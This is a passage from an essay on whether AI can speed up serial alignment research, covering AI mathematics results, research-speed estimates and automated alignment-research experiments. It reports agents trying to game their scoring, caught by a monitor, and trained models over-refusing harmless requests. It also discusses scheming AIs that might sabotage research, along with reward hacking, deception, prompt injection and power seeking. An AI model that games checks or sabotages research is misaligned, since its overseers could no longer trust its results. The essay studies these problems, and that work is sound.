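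Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar distinction in August. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes him as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". He added that OpenAI had tried other major problems but had not yet solved them. Within weeks, a stronger model solved one of the most famous. None of the results described here builds a new branch of mathematics or poses an interesting new conjecture, although the new code in the Unique Games proof comes close. It shows that an AI can invent a mathematical object to solve a stated problem, and some important concepts began as tools for a single problem.

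Tao regards solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Two days before OpenAI's agents finished, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of further advances. People who spend years on a famous problem also produce ideas for later problems. An AI that goes straight to the answer may have skipped that work instead of doing it faster.

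Understanding has lagged behind proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent weeks rewriting a draft they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson thought nobody yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. But people can sometimes learn from an AI proof quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the main technique one week later to disprove another major conjecture.

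### Two readings for alignment

These results are strong evidence against the idea that deep theoretical work takes a fixed number of years. Soares's toy model assumes that nobody can finish 25 years of work any sooner, yet a single agent has done in hours what specialists had failed to do over whole careers. The Navier–Stokes project also had steps that depended on earlier ones. The agents needed the Euler proof, and then one another's intermediate results, and they still finished within four days. Parts of alignment theory are ready for the same approach. Some of the questions about debate that UK AISI wants answered belong to complexity theory, the same field as the Unique Games Conjecture, and AI could probably work through many of them quickly.

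A defender of MIRI can reply that mathematics has exact statements and automatic checking, and that conceptual alignment research lacks both. OpenAI could have thousands of agents try different approaches because it would know when one had succeeded.

Exact statements seem to be the more important of the two. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, but by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn only three results and repaired 14. Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose an AI proves that a training method always produces an honest model. If the definition of honesty overlooks misleading silence, the model can still deceive people even if the proof is flawless. Finding the right definition is the kind of step that Soares expects to take years, and proving theorems faster doesn't directly shorten it.

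AI mathematics may help indirectly. Researchers often discover that a definition is wrong by working out what follows from it. If that takes an afternoon instead of a year, they can try many more definitions, as long as somebody notices when a consequence is absurd.

Some alignment theorists have discussed recruiting mathematicians now that AI has disrupted mathematics. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant doubted that anyone could point newcomers at the core of the alignment problem. If nobody can explain a problem well enough for a talented mathematician to start on it, writing a prompt for 10,000 AI agents will be difficult too.

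Suppose one of Soares's 25-year pieces takes 15 years of finding the right concepts and ten years of solving the problems those concepts make it possible to state. If AI makes only the solving 100 times faster, the piece still takes 15.1 years. If it also makes the search for concepts ten times faster, the piece takes 1.6 years. The mathematics of 2026 is good evidence that AI can greatly speed up the solving, but little evidence about the search for concepts. A more direct test of the search would be to train a model only on texts from before a conceptual advance and see how long it takes to make that advance, for example to get from physics up to 1924 to quantum mechanics.

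## Could AI researchers fit years of thought into months?

A developer that uses AI systems for alignment research could run many of them at once, and each might work faster than a person. Only the extra speed would directly shorten serial work.

The essayist Gwern argues that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, because electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons. An AI no cleverer than a person could therefore think much faster. The speedup depends on how quickly the model produces text and how much text it needs to match a person's thinking.

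### Fifteen months of research in a month

In 2023, Lukas Finnveden of Open Philanthropy estimated how much alignment research a cautious AI developer could fit into a short pause. In his scenario, the developer stays ahead of its competitors until its next advance would carry a serious risk of an AI takeover. It then stops all capabilities research and uses its AI for alignment research until its competitors catch up.

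His estimate of the speed has four steps.

1. A language model writes one token after another, and each depends on the ones before it. Finnveden assumed that a single stream of text would run at 50 tokens a second.
2. He assumed that 100 tokens would achieve as much as a human researcher does in one second, and that the model could write them as ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. A second of human research therefore takes as long as writing ten tokens, which makes each token in the sequence worth 0.1 researcher-seconds.
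3. At 50 tokens a second, the AI does five seconds of human research every second.
4. People work about eight hours a day and computers can work for 24, so the AI gains another factor of three.

50 × 0.1 × (24/8) = 15

Each month of lead would therefore allow 15 months of serial research. A model writes one token at a time but reads existing text all at once, so ten streams can act as one researcher. Finnveden's companion post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), describes a hypothetical AI that splits into ten copies, follows ten lines of thought, and then merges them almost instantly.

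The number of AI researchers a developer could run can be estimated from the computing power used for training. Training a model means running it on an enormous amount of text, much of it in parallel, so a developer with enough chips to train a model can also run many copies of it afterwards. Finnveden used a common rule of 20 tokens of training text for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Training on a token takes about three times as much computing power as generating one, so training takes as much as generating 60 tokens per parameter. His model had 11 trillion parameters, about the most that a quarter of the world's AI chips in early 2023 could have trained in a year. Generating 60 tokens per parameter over a year comes to a little over 20 million tokens a second, though Finnveden used 23 million.

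At 50 tokens a second, that is 460,000 streams, or 46,000 researchers with ten streams each. Finnveden gives 15,000, which seems to be a slip. He divided the AI's total output, 230,000 researcher-seconds every second, by a speed-up of 15 that accounts for humans working only eight hours a day, but he didn't adjust the output for this. Adjusting it triples the output to 690,000, and dividing that by 15 gives 46,000.

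The correction triples the labour without changing the serial speed. In a month, 46,000 researchers working at 15 times human speed do 57,500 person-years of research. In Soares's toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years in total, so after a month the developer would have 57 times the labour it needs. But it would be only 15 months into each 25-year piece. It would need 20 months of lead to finish, and nearly all of its AI researchers would be idle for most of that time.

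More computing power would mostly add researchers rather than make each one think faster. Finnveden estimated that training a model with 1,000 times as much computing power, in four months instead of 12, could allow about 100 times as many copies to run. That would mean 4.6 million researchers, each still 15 times as fast as a person. They might be slower, because larger models often have more layers for each token to pass through.

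### How good are the guesses?

Finnveden admitted that he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens per researcher-second. The split into ten streams was also an assumption, and it matters more for serial work. The table keeps the total at 100 tokens and varies how many the AI has to write in sequence.

| Tokens in sequence per researcher-second | AI researchers | Serial research per month of lead | Lead needed for a 25-year piece |
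|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 | 150 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 46,000 | 15 months | 20 months |
| 100 | 460,000 | 1.5 months | 16 years 8 months |

The AI does 57,500 person-years of research a month in every row. A developer can't use a forecast of that total alone to work out whether it needs two months or 16 years.

Finnveden's guess of 50 tokens a second has held up well. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, and its fast mode is roughly 2.5 times as fast. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, also from 2026, writes 78.1 tokens a second. If Finnveden's other assumptions are right, a 25-year piece of work would take 19 months at Opus 5's standard speed and less than eight months in fast mode.

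The value of each token has probably changed more than the speed at which models generate tokens. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 13 million tokens each. At ten sequential tokens per researcher-second, that equals about 360 hours of human thought, or nine working weeks. Specialists had spent far longer on the problem without solving it, so ten tokens from a 2026 model may accomplish considerably more than a mathematician does in a second. But this evidence comes from a precisely stated problem, and 10,000 agents searching simultaneously had many chances to find a short route to a solution.

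Steps other than writing also take time. Alderson, a software blogger, describes an AI agent whose model became five times as fast but whose turns became only twice as fast, because 25 seconds of other steps took as long as before. If writing originally took about 40 seconds of a 65-second turn, even an instantaneous model would make the turn only 2.6 times as fast. Alderson expects mathematics research to be an exception, since it can use huge amounts of uninterrupted reasoning. Alignment theory may be another, but alignment experiments have to wait for models to train, which is one of Trammell's bottlenecks.

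### What could stop the AI researchers from working at full speed?

Finnveden named several problems with his scenario, including that human supervisors may be too slow or too few if the AI can't safely do research without them. If people need a week to check each year of AI research before the next year's work begins, the 25-year piece takes about 26 months instead of 20. If they need a week to check each month of research, the checking alone takes almost six years, however fast the AI is. Hiring more supervisors helps only if they can divide the checking between them. Finnveden imagined AI researchers writing huge programs in languages they had invented, and a person having to judge whether one line was a security flaw.

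He did expect the checking to be easier while AI needed many tokens to match a second of human thought, because each token would contain only a small step that a person could follow. But writing out many small steps in sequence also makes an AI slower. In the table, the AI that needs 100 sequential tokens might be the easiest to supervise, but it takes more than 16 years.

The model would also be very tempting to steal. A theft would immediately erase the cautious developer's lead, and its work might mainly have helped careless competitors build superintelligence sooner. Even without a theft, the developer might not be able to afford to keep an expensive model to itself, and selling access could reveal how the model works.

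Finnveden also wasn't sure that AI this useful would be safe to use. Nobody knows whether AI will become good at alignment research before it becomes dangerous. A developer also needs good reason to believe its system is safe, which is a higher bar than the system being safe. He therefore thought automated research could save an otherwise hopeless situation, but that having to rely on it under a short deadline would be very scary. A collective slowdown would be much safer, and researchers could still use AI to help with their work during it.

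### The plan to automate alignment research

Jan Leike, then the head of alignment at OpenAI, had proposed a plan of this kind in 2022. He thought a complete solution to alignment might be beyond people, so they should first build a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. He said the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let companies turn computing power into progress. He also found it much easier to recognize a good idea than to come up with one, so people could ask a model for a million ideas and pick the best. He conceded that such an AI might be close to one that speeds up AI development more than alignment.

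A reader who liked the plan warned that alignment might contain "long serial dependencies", which would make it hard to scale up the work quickly without earlier preparation. A million AI researchers might then become available before anyone had done that preparation.

Christiano defended a similar view in June 2022, in reply to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepted much of the list, including that AI might go from having a large impact to transforming the world within months. But he thought Yudkowsky probably underestimated how useful AI would become for alignment before it was catastrophically dangerous. He expected AI to start by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes. By the time it could double the pace of AI research, he expected it to greatly speed up alignment research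 too.

Christiano also thought AI's speed and low cost would make it transformative before it understood most of the world better than people do. He originally added that it would make human contributions to alignment obsolete by then, but withdrew this after a reader questioned it.

Leike and Christiano both relied on the idea that checking a solution is easier than inventing one, which Christiano thought was true in virtually every field. One critic of Leike's plan offered cryptography as a harder case, roughly guessing that designing AES, a widely used method of encryption, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what attacks a good design has to withstand. Cryptographers still can't prove that AES is secure. If alignment is similar, most of the time will go into learning to recognize a good answer, and an AI that produces proposals quickly won't save much time unless it can also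 speed up that learning.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work. It aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

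OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never received anything close to its 20%. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the same source said a lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

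The team's failure is weak evidence about whether the plan can work because, by these accounts, the team didn't get the computing power the plan needed. The failure is more worrying for Finnveden's scenario, in which a developer stops improving its AI when competition is most intense and uses all of it for alignment. OpenAI reportedly wouldn't provide a fifth of its 2023 computing power when much less was at stake.

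Leike moved to Anthropic and continued the work there. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he called an automated alignment researcher "in sight". Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts of models' behaviour. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team can lose a quarter of its people and still do as much work, each remaining person is doing a third more, which is useful but far less than a factor of 15. By August 2026, Anthropic was studying whether agents could train common faults, such as deception, out of other models.

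Leike's team had made much less progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no reliable measure of success. He thought this might not matter very much, because decisions that depend on research taste took a very small fraction of the team's time. If that fraction is 5%, automating everything else could make the team up to 20 times as fast, and a piece of work that takes 25 years could take as little as 15 months. But the team does mostly empirical research. In conceptual research, deciding which ideas are worth pursuing may take most of the time, so automating the rest would save much less.

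### Start with the research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more detailed case for automation in 2025. He borrowed Leike's idea of a minimal product and defined it as AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Making such an AI safe should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. So if people could align a superintelligence without such an AI, they could also do it by building one first, and probably sooner.

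He expects the main difficulty to be checking the AI's work, so he compares how people check research in different fields. Some capabilities research only has to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Biology and physics are less simple, but experiments and mathematics have settled many of their disputes. In philosophy and long-range forecasting, people can often do little except think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

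Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is like ordinary science. The conceptual part, which includes overall strategy and theories of what an agent is, is more like philosophy. He expects a safe superintelligence to need much more conceptual research, but is cautiously optimistic that the first automated alignment researchers won't need major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

He therefore suggests automating empirical research first, and using it to find better ways of checking everything else. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on whether AI debates help people judge difficult questions, or whether models that are honest when people can check them stay honest when people can't. They could also look inside models for signs of scheming (secretly seeking power while appearing to cooperate). If the new checks were good enough, developers could use them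 to decide when to trust AI with conceptual research.

Soares used Einstein's work on relativity as an example of thinking that takes one person years. Carlsmith doesn't count that work as conceptual research, though it is conceptual in the everyday sense, because people could check it with experiments and mathematics. Both can be right, since a theory that takes years to find can still be easy to test. An AI 15 times as fast as Einstein would get through his eight years on general relativity in a little over six months, and physicists could then test the theory's predictions. Fast AI should help most with this kind of serial work.

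However, Carlsmith's plan also requires developers to automate the experiments first, then use them to improve the checks, and only then automate the conceptual work. If the first two steps take a year, 25 years of conceptual work would be finished after 32 months instead of 20, unless human theorists have already done some of it.

One reader objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too. The reader had found two very different figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical messengers, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm the contradiction. The reader thought one group had made a wrong assumption about what it was measuring. Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested this explanation, people could probably test it. The reader answered that although people can check the insights an AI gives them, they can't check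 whether it has missed any.

Interpretability researchers may have lost years to a missed insight like this, if Cammarata is right that he and Olah misread their original example of superposition. Carlsmith answers that missed insights would also hold back automated capabilities research, giving companies a strong reason to solve the problem. That might eventually help alignment, but a developer with a short lead would still need a way to tell whether its AI had overlooked something important.

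A scheming AI would be more dangerous, because it might sabotage the research. Carlsmith hopes that the first AIs capable of this work won't be schemers, or that developers can detect and prevent scheming. As a last resort, developers could have untrusted AIs do research that people can check very thoroughly. He thinks this option should scare people, and that they should look for another plan first. Using untrusted AIs would also be much harder for conceptual research, where the checks are weakest.

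### When a pause would be most useful

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues that a developer who can pause only briefly might do best to save the pause for a "sweet spot", when AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. On Finnveden's numbers, a month's pause in the sweet spot gives AI researchers 15 months of serial work, while a month's pause before then gives human researchers one month.

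This would greatly weaken Soares's argument against accepting help in exchange for an earlier AGI. In his example, accepting the help leaves each of the four long pieces a year short when AGI arrives, which he called a death sentence. The developer could make up that year by pausing for about 24 days, provided that it had safe AI that could do this kind of thinking 15 times as fast as people.

MIRI's leaders doubt that automated alignment research would work. As Carlsmith understands their view, neither AI nor ordinary people can make enough progress on alignment, so the world needs a long pause in which to develop people with enhanced abilities. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement, but worries that it would take too long if AI is advancing quickly. He would rather seriously try automated research before giving up on it.

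Carlsmith admits that there may be no sweet spot, or that AI may pass through it too quickly for anyone to use it. A 25-year piece of work would need 20 months there, during which the same AI could also be speeding up its own development. He also accepts that people have good reason to distrust a company that races to the brink while promising to stop at the last moment. Soares made much the same complaint about his imaginary conscientious researcher. Practising restraint earlier might make a later pause more likely, so Carlsmith doesn't think the case for waiting is conclusive.

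### Is human research worth doing now?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) argues that if AI can soon do years of research in months, whether it is worthwhile for people to continue depends on how human and AI work combine. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so they get more out of the AI if they understand the subject better.

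Suppose ten people do alignment research for the ten years before AI takes over the work, contributing 100 person-years. In the additive model, this would save Finnveden's 46,000 AI researchers little more than an hour if all of the work could be divided among them. But if one of the ten people spends the decade on a serial problem that takes 25 years, only 15 years of work remain, and the AI needs 12 months to finish it instead of 20. Human work can therefore be worth eight months of lead even in the additive model, as long as people choose the serial part.

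Early work is even more valuable under the multiplicative model. If ten years of study let people direct AI twice as effectively, the 20 months could fall to ten, and the same understanding might help with other problems. If nobody understands the problem well enough to direct the AI at all, extra computing power would not help.

There is some evidence for each model. One reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post found language models useful only on subjects the reader almost understood already, because wrong answers on other subjects were too hard to spot. However, OpenAI's October results in mathematics mostly came from one agent with one prompt, so expert direction may matter little once somebody has stated a problem precisely. The multiplicative model seems more plausible for conceptual alignment research, where people are still working out what to ask.

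Another reader thought that people who want AI to solve a problem should work on supervising AI instead of on the problem itself. The reader expected that developers wouldn't lack expert managers for long, but might be unable to use their most capable models because doing so would be unsafe. Better supervision, the reader argued, would also help with everyone's problems at once. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody has a scientific way to measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so nobody can tell how much safer supervision makes it. He thought that learning to measure this requires the same fundamental research the reader wanted to postpone.

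The discussion also listed work to do before AI takes over the research: supervision methods that make automated research safe, problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as policy and very conceptual questions, and problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI can speed up. The list's example of the last kind was the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Preparing a problem for AI could save more time than starting to solve it. If AI can't speed up a 25-year piece of work at all, three years of human progress leave 22 years to do. If people instead spend those three years making the problem precise enough for AI, then even if the AI still has all 25 years of thinking to do, it finishes 20 months later.

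## What have automated alignment researchers done so far?

In 2023, Finnveden could only guess how well AI systems would perform as researchers. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research on their own. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained models, interpreted the results and chose what to try next. Every problem came with a numerical score, so the work was at the empirical, divisible end of the range Soares describes.

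### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April 2026 experiment dealt with weak-to-strong supervision. People may eventually have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and some of what they teach will be wrong. Researchers can already study a version of this problem by using a small model to teach a larger one, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. A good training method gets the larger model to learn from the smaller one without copying its mistakes.

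The score is called "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student would get 80% right after training on correct answers. If the student gets 70% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered half the gap, a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

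In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The student model had four billion parameters and the teacher half a billion, and the main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store of code. They submitted their answers to a separate server, which returned the PGR.

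The agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each, and cost roughly $18,000. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The people were tuning known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and used the scores to guide their search, so 0.97 probably overstates how well their best method would do on new questions.

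Tests on other problems had mixed results. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

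Wen and colleagues suspect that the production test failed because they tried only one simple way of getting the model to express its preferences. They also concluded that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. The agents solved the small problem very well, but nobody has shown that their solution helps with a model people actually use. Anthropic cautions that the problem it chose was "unusually well-suited to automation" because a single number measures success.

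### Giving the agents different starting points

Nine copies of one model may all have the same idea, so the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. For example, one agent began with interpretability tools and another with giving some training examples more weight than others. The researchers also ran a second team of nine without assigned starting points.

The second team soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own answers. It progressed more slowly and finished at a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. By this comparison, giving each agent a vague suggestion added about 0.28, more than the two people had achieved in a week. Such suggestions seem to be a very low-effort example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. But there was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference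 could be luck.

In preliminary runs, the agents did worse with more detailed instructions. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, they committed to full experiments before checking the underlying assumptions with smaller tests. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of those ideas were similar, and others sounded sensible but didn't work. The best way to share findings was to copy all of them into every agent's workspace, where agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for.

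Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could, in principle, fit months of human research into hours. Their own experiment gives a reason for caution, because a training run could take nearly two hours. Nine agents worked for 89 hours each, about 800 hours in total, so each had time for at least 44 training runs in sequence. If 800 agents did the same amount of work in one hour, many would not finish their first experiment, and hardly any would have time to build on another agent's result.

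### Ten alignment failures, two days each

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered a wider range of problems. It included ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already had tests for. A team of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for up to 48 hours, using open models with two to seven billion parameters. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents couldn't have the model imitate a stronger one.

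Three to five tests measured each behaviour. On each test, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third scores 43%, while the ordinary average would be 63%. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero.

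| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
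| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

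For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they usually made the models behave better when another AI tried to provoke the failure in conversation.

The winning methods all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a retitled version of the paper, says only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

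Agents in both experiments sometimes tried to game the scoring. In August, a monitor detected this in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%), none of which won. The true rate could be higher because the monitor may have missed some attempts, though the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to hide. In April, the researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they hadn't predicted any of the tricks. People therefore still had to inspect the agents' work, even though a computer scored it.

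### Ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

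This doesn't show that five agents are better than an experienced researcher, because the people wrote down an idea without testing it and couldn't revise it after seeing the result, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. Because the scores are noisy, the best of that many attempts will also look somewhat better than it is. The researchers who ran the experiment don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

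April's comparison has the opposite weakness, because the people had a week to revise their work but were tuning existing methods. Neither experiment measured what good researchers would achieve if they could choose their own methods and had time to learn from their results. The cost difference is clearer. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

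The August study also tested whether agents benefit from human guidance. Thirty teams started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This is some evidence for Gietelink Oldenziel's additive model, in which the AI doesn't need people to direct it. But every team could read the published literature, which is full of human ideas. People had also already chosen the problems and built the tests, and most of the human understanding may have gone into that work.

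### What the agents gained from one another

Trammell proposed a test that varies the number of agents working on one problem over a fixed period, but neither paper reports one. The teams had five, eight, nine or 12 members, but they worked on different problems or under different conditions, so the studies can't show how much faster ten agents are than five. They do contain some less direct evidence.

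In one test, five agents working on sycophancy without seeing one another's results closed 17.1% of the gap in their first 150 scored methods, compared with 23.3% for a team with the usual shared forum. If the difference is real, about a quarter of the ordinary team's progress came from learning from one another, and five agents searching separately would have made the rest anyway. However, this comparison used only one run of each version, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a version, the results varied by more than the 6.2-point difference.

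They also repeated the idea from April of starting agents in different directions, but with a different result. On jailbreaks, they compared seven teams given five human ideas, one per agent, with seven teams whose agents all shared one idea and seven given none. The teams with five ideas started with more varied methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and they finished no better than the others. Across the ten main runs, teams that explored more widely didn't score higher either.

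Both results could be right. The August agents were newer models and began with a survey of published methods, so they may have needed less help finding a good approach. On several problems, nearly all of them chose the most common method in the literature, and it worked. When the obvious approach is good enough, five agents refining it may do as well as five exploring alternatives. Variety should matter more when the obvious approach fails, as Soares expects it to in the hardest parts of alignment. But the August comparison used seven teams of each kind and the April comparison used only one of each, so April's result needs repeating.

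Running the agents for longer had limited benefits. In a larger test, 12 agents with eight chips each spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model. Their best acceptable score was 20.2 after the first day and 38.7 by the third. They then submitted another 112 attempts over 80 hours (960 agent-hours, more than the whole April experiment) without beating that score.

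Labour clearly didn't limit that team after the third day. Some earlier and later attempts scored higher but failed other checks, mostly because the model had started refusing harmless requests. A second team, working on a 32-billion-parameter model, kept improving slowly until the last day, from 17.1 after one day to 21.6 after seven.

The tests may also have limited progress. When the researchers examined the deception methods through conversations with another AI, a method from the middle of the rankings did about as well as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. This check covered only four methods for each of two failures, but it suggests that the gains between the middle and the top of the rankings were partly progress on the tests rather than on the behaviour. If so, more agents would mostly produce more progress on the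 tests.

Using too few tests made this much worse. A team scored on a single prompt injection test closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and did worse than the original model on a third. Wen and colleagues concluded in April that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August results support this, at least for problems like these. People can build evaluations for different failures in parallel, so this bottleneck isn't necessarily serial.

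### Claude Sonnet 5 works on its successor

Most of these experiments used a strong model to improve much weaker ones, but a developer would need today's model to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by a standard index. The early version had received some training relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models.

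In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, whereas published recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands or more.

This is the closest anyone has come to Leike's plan, and it took only two and a half days. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the audit score, while a company's alignment training also has to prevent failures the audit doesn't cover. The researchers caution that the result doesn't apply to alignment overall. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive long further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

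The experiment also reproduced something Anthropic already knew how to do. If alignment mostly means fixing known failures that have good tests, a developer with a lead of a few months could repeat this process many times. The people who worry most about serial time expect the remaining difficulty to lie in failures that nobody has recognized or can measure. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the problems they want to work on, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve.

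### Teams of up to 1,000 agents

The largest experiment since then was in mathematics. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 agents repeat Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, whereas dozens of agents had needed 11 days in September. If "dozens" means about 50, a team 20 times as large finished in about a ninth of the time.

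That ratio doesn't measure how well the work divides, because other things also changed. The agents used a newer model, wrote a proof one-seventh as long, and started with 47 proved intermediate results from the first attempt. But they had no researcher to direct them and lacked the specialized platform that had coordinated the first team.

The 1,000 agents wrote about two billion tokens, an average of two million each. If they wrote at the 50 tokens a second that Finnveden assumes, this took about 11 hours per agent, so the average agent spent most of the 28.7 hours on something other than writing, such as checking proofs or waiting for work.

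Ordinary computing problems also limited the size of the team. When the agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs of that size. To fix this, they gave each agent its own virtual machine and had the agents claim tasks and record finished work in a shared database, which allowed a tenfold increase in team size. Trammell expected AI teams to gain from tools like these.

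Other experiments in late 2026 suggest that how agents are organized matters at least as much as how many there are, though none of the experiments used Anthropic's alignment problems. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents did better than one on three of four tasks. They raised the average best score by 21% on a programming contest problem, but did no better than one agent at improving the training of a small language model. Their progress levelled off even when they could communicate. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents without assigned work repeatedly built the same feature.

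*AReaL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organizing agents that write fast programs for AI chips. Agents that shared their findings and had specialized roles wrote programs that ran in 2–28% less time than those of independent agents, and 1–34% less than those of agents that only shared. These ranges imply that on at least one task, sharing without roles was worse than not sharing. This fits April's finding that agents benefit from different directions, and it suggests that more communication doesn't always help.

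Sharing can also let one agent mislead another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) adapts the April set-up for two agents, one of which can sway the other only through the shared forum, by choosing which results to post and making its own approach sound promising. The experiment studies persuasion, not research output, but a developer with thousands of agents building on one another's reports would have to worry about both.

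A team sometimes needs better infrastructure rather than more members. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a project with more than 1,000 agent sessions in which agents queued for chips that were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a chip while doing preparatory work that didn't need one. After a restart that fixed this and made several other changes, the team evaluated 3.6 times as many programs an hour on the same chips. Adding agents would probably just have lengthened the queue, though the researchers haven't tested this by varying the number of agents.

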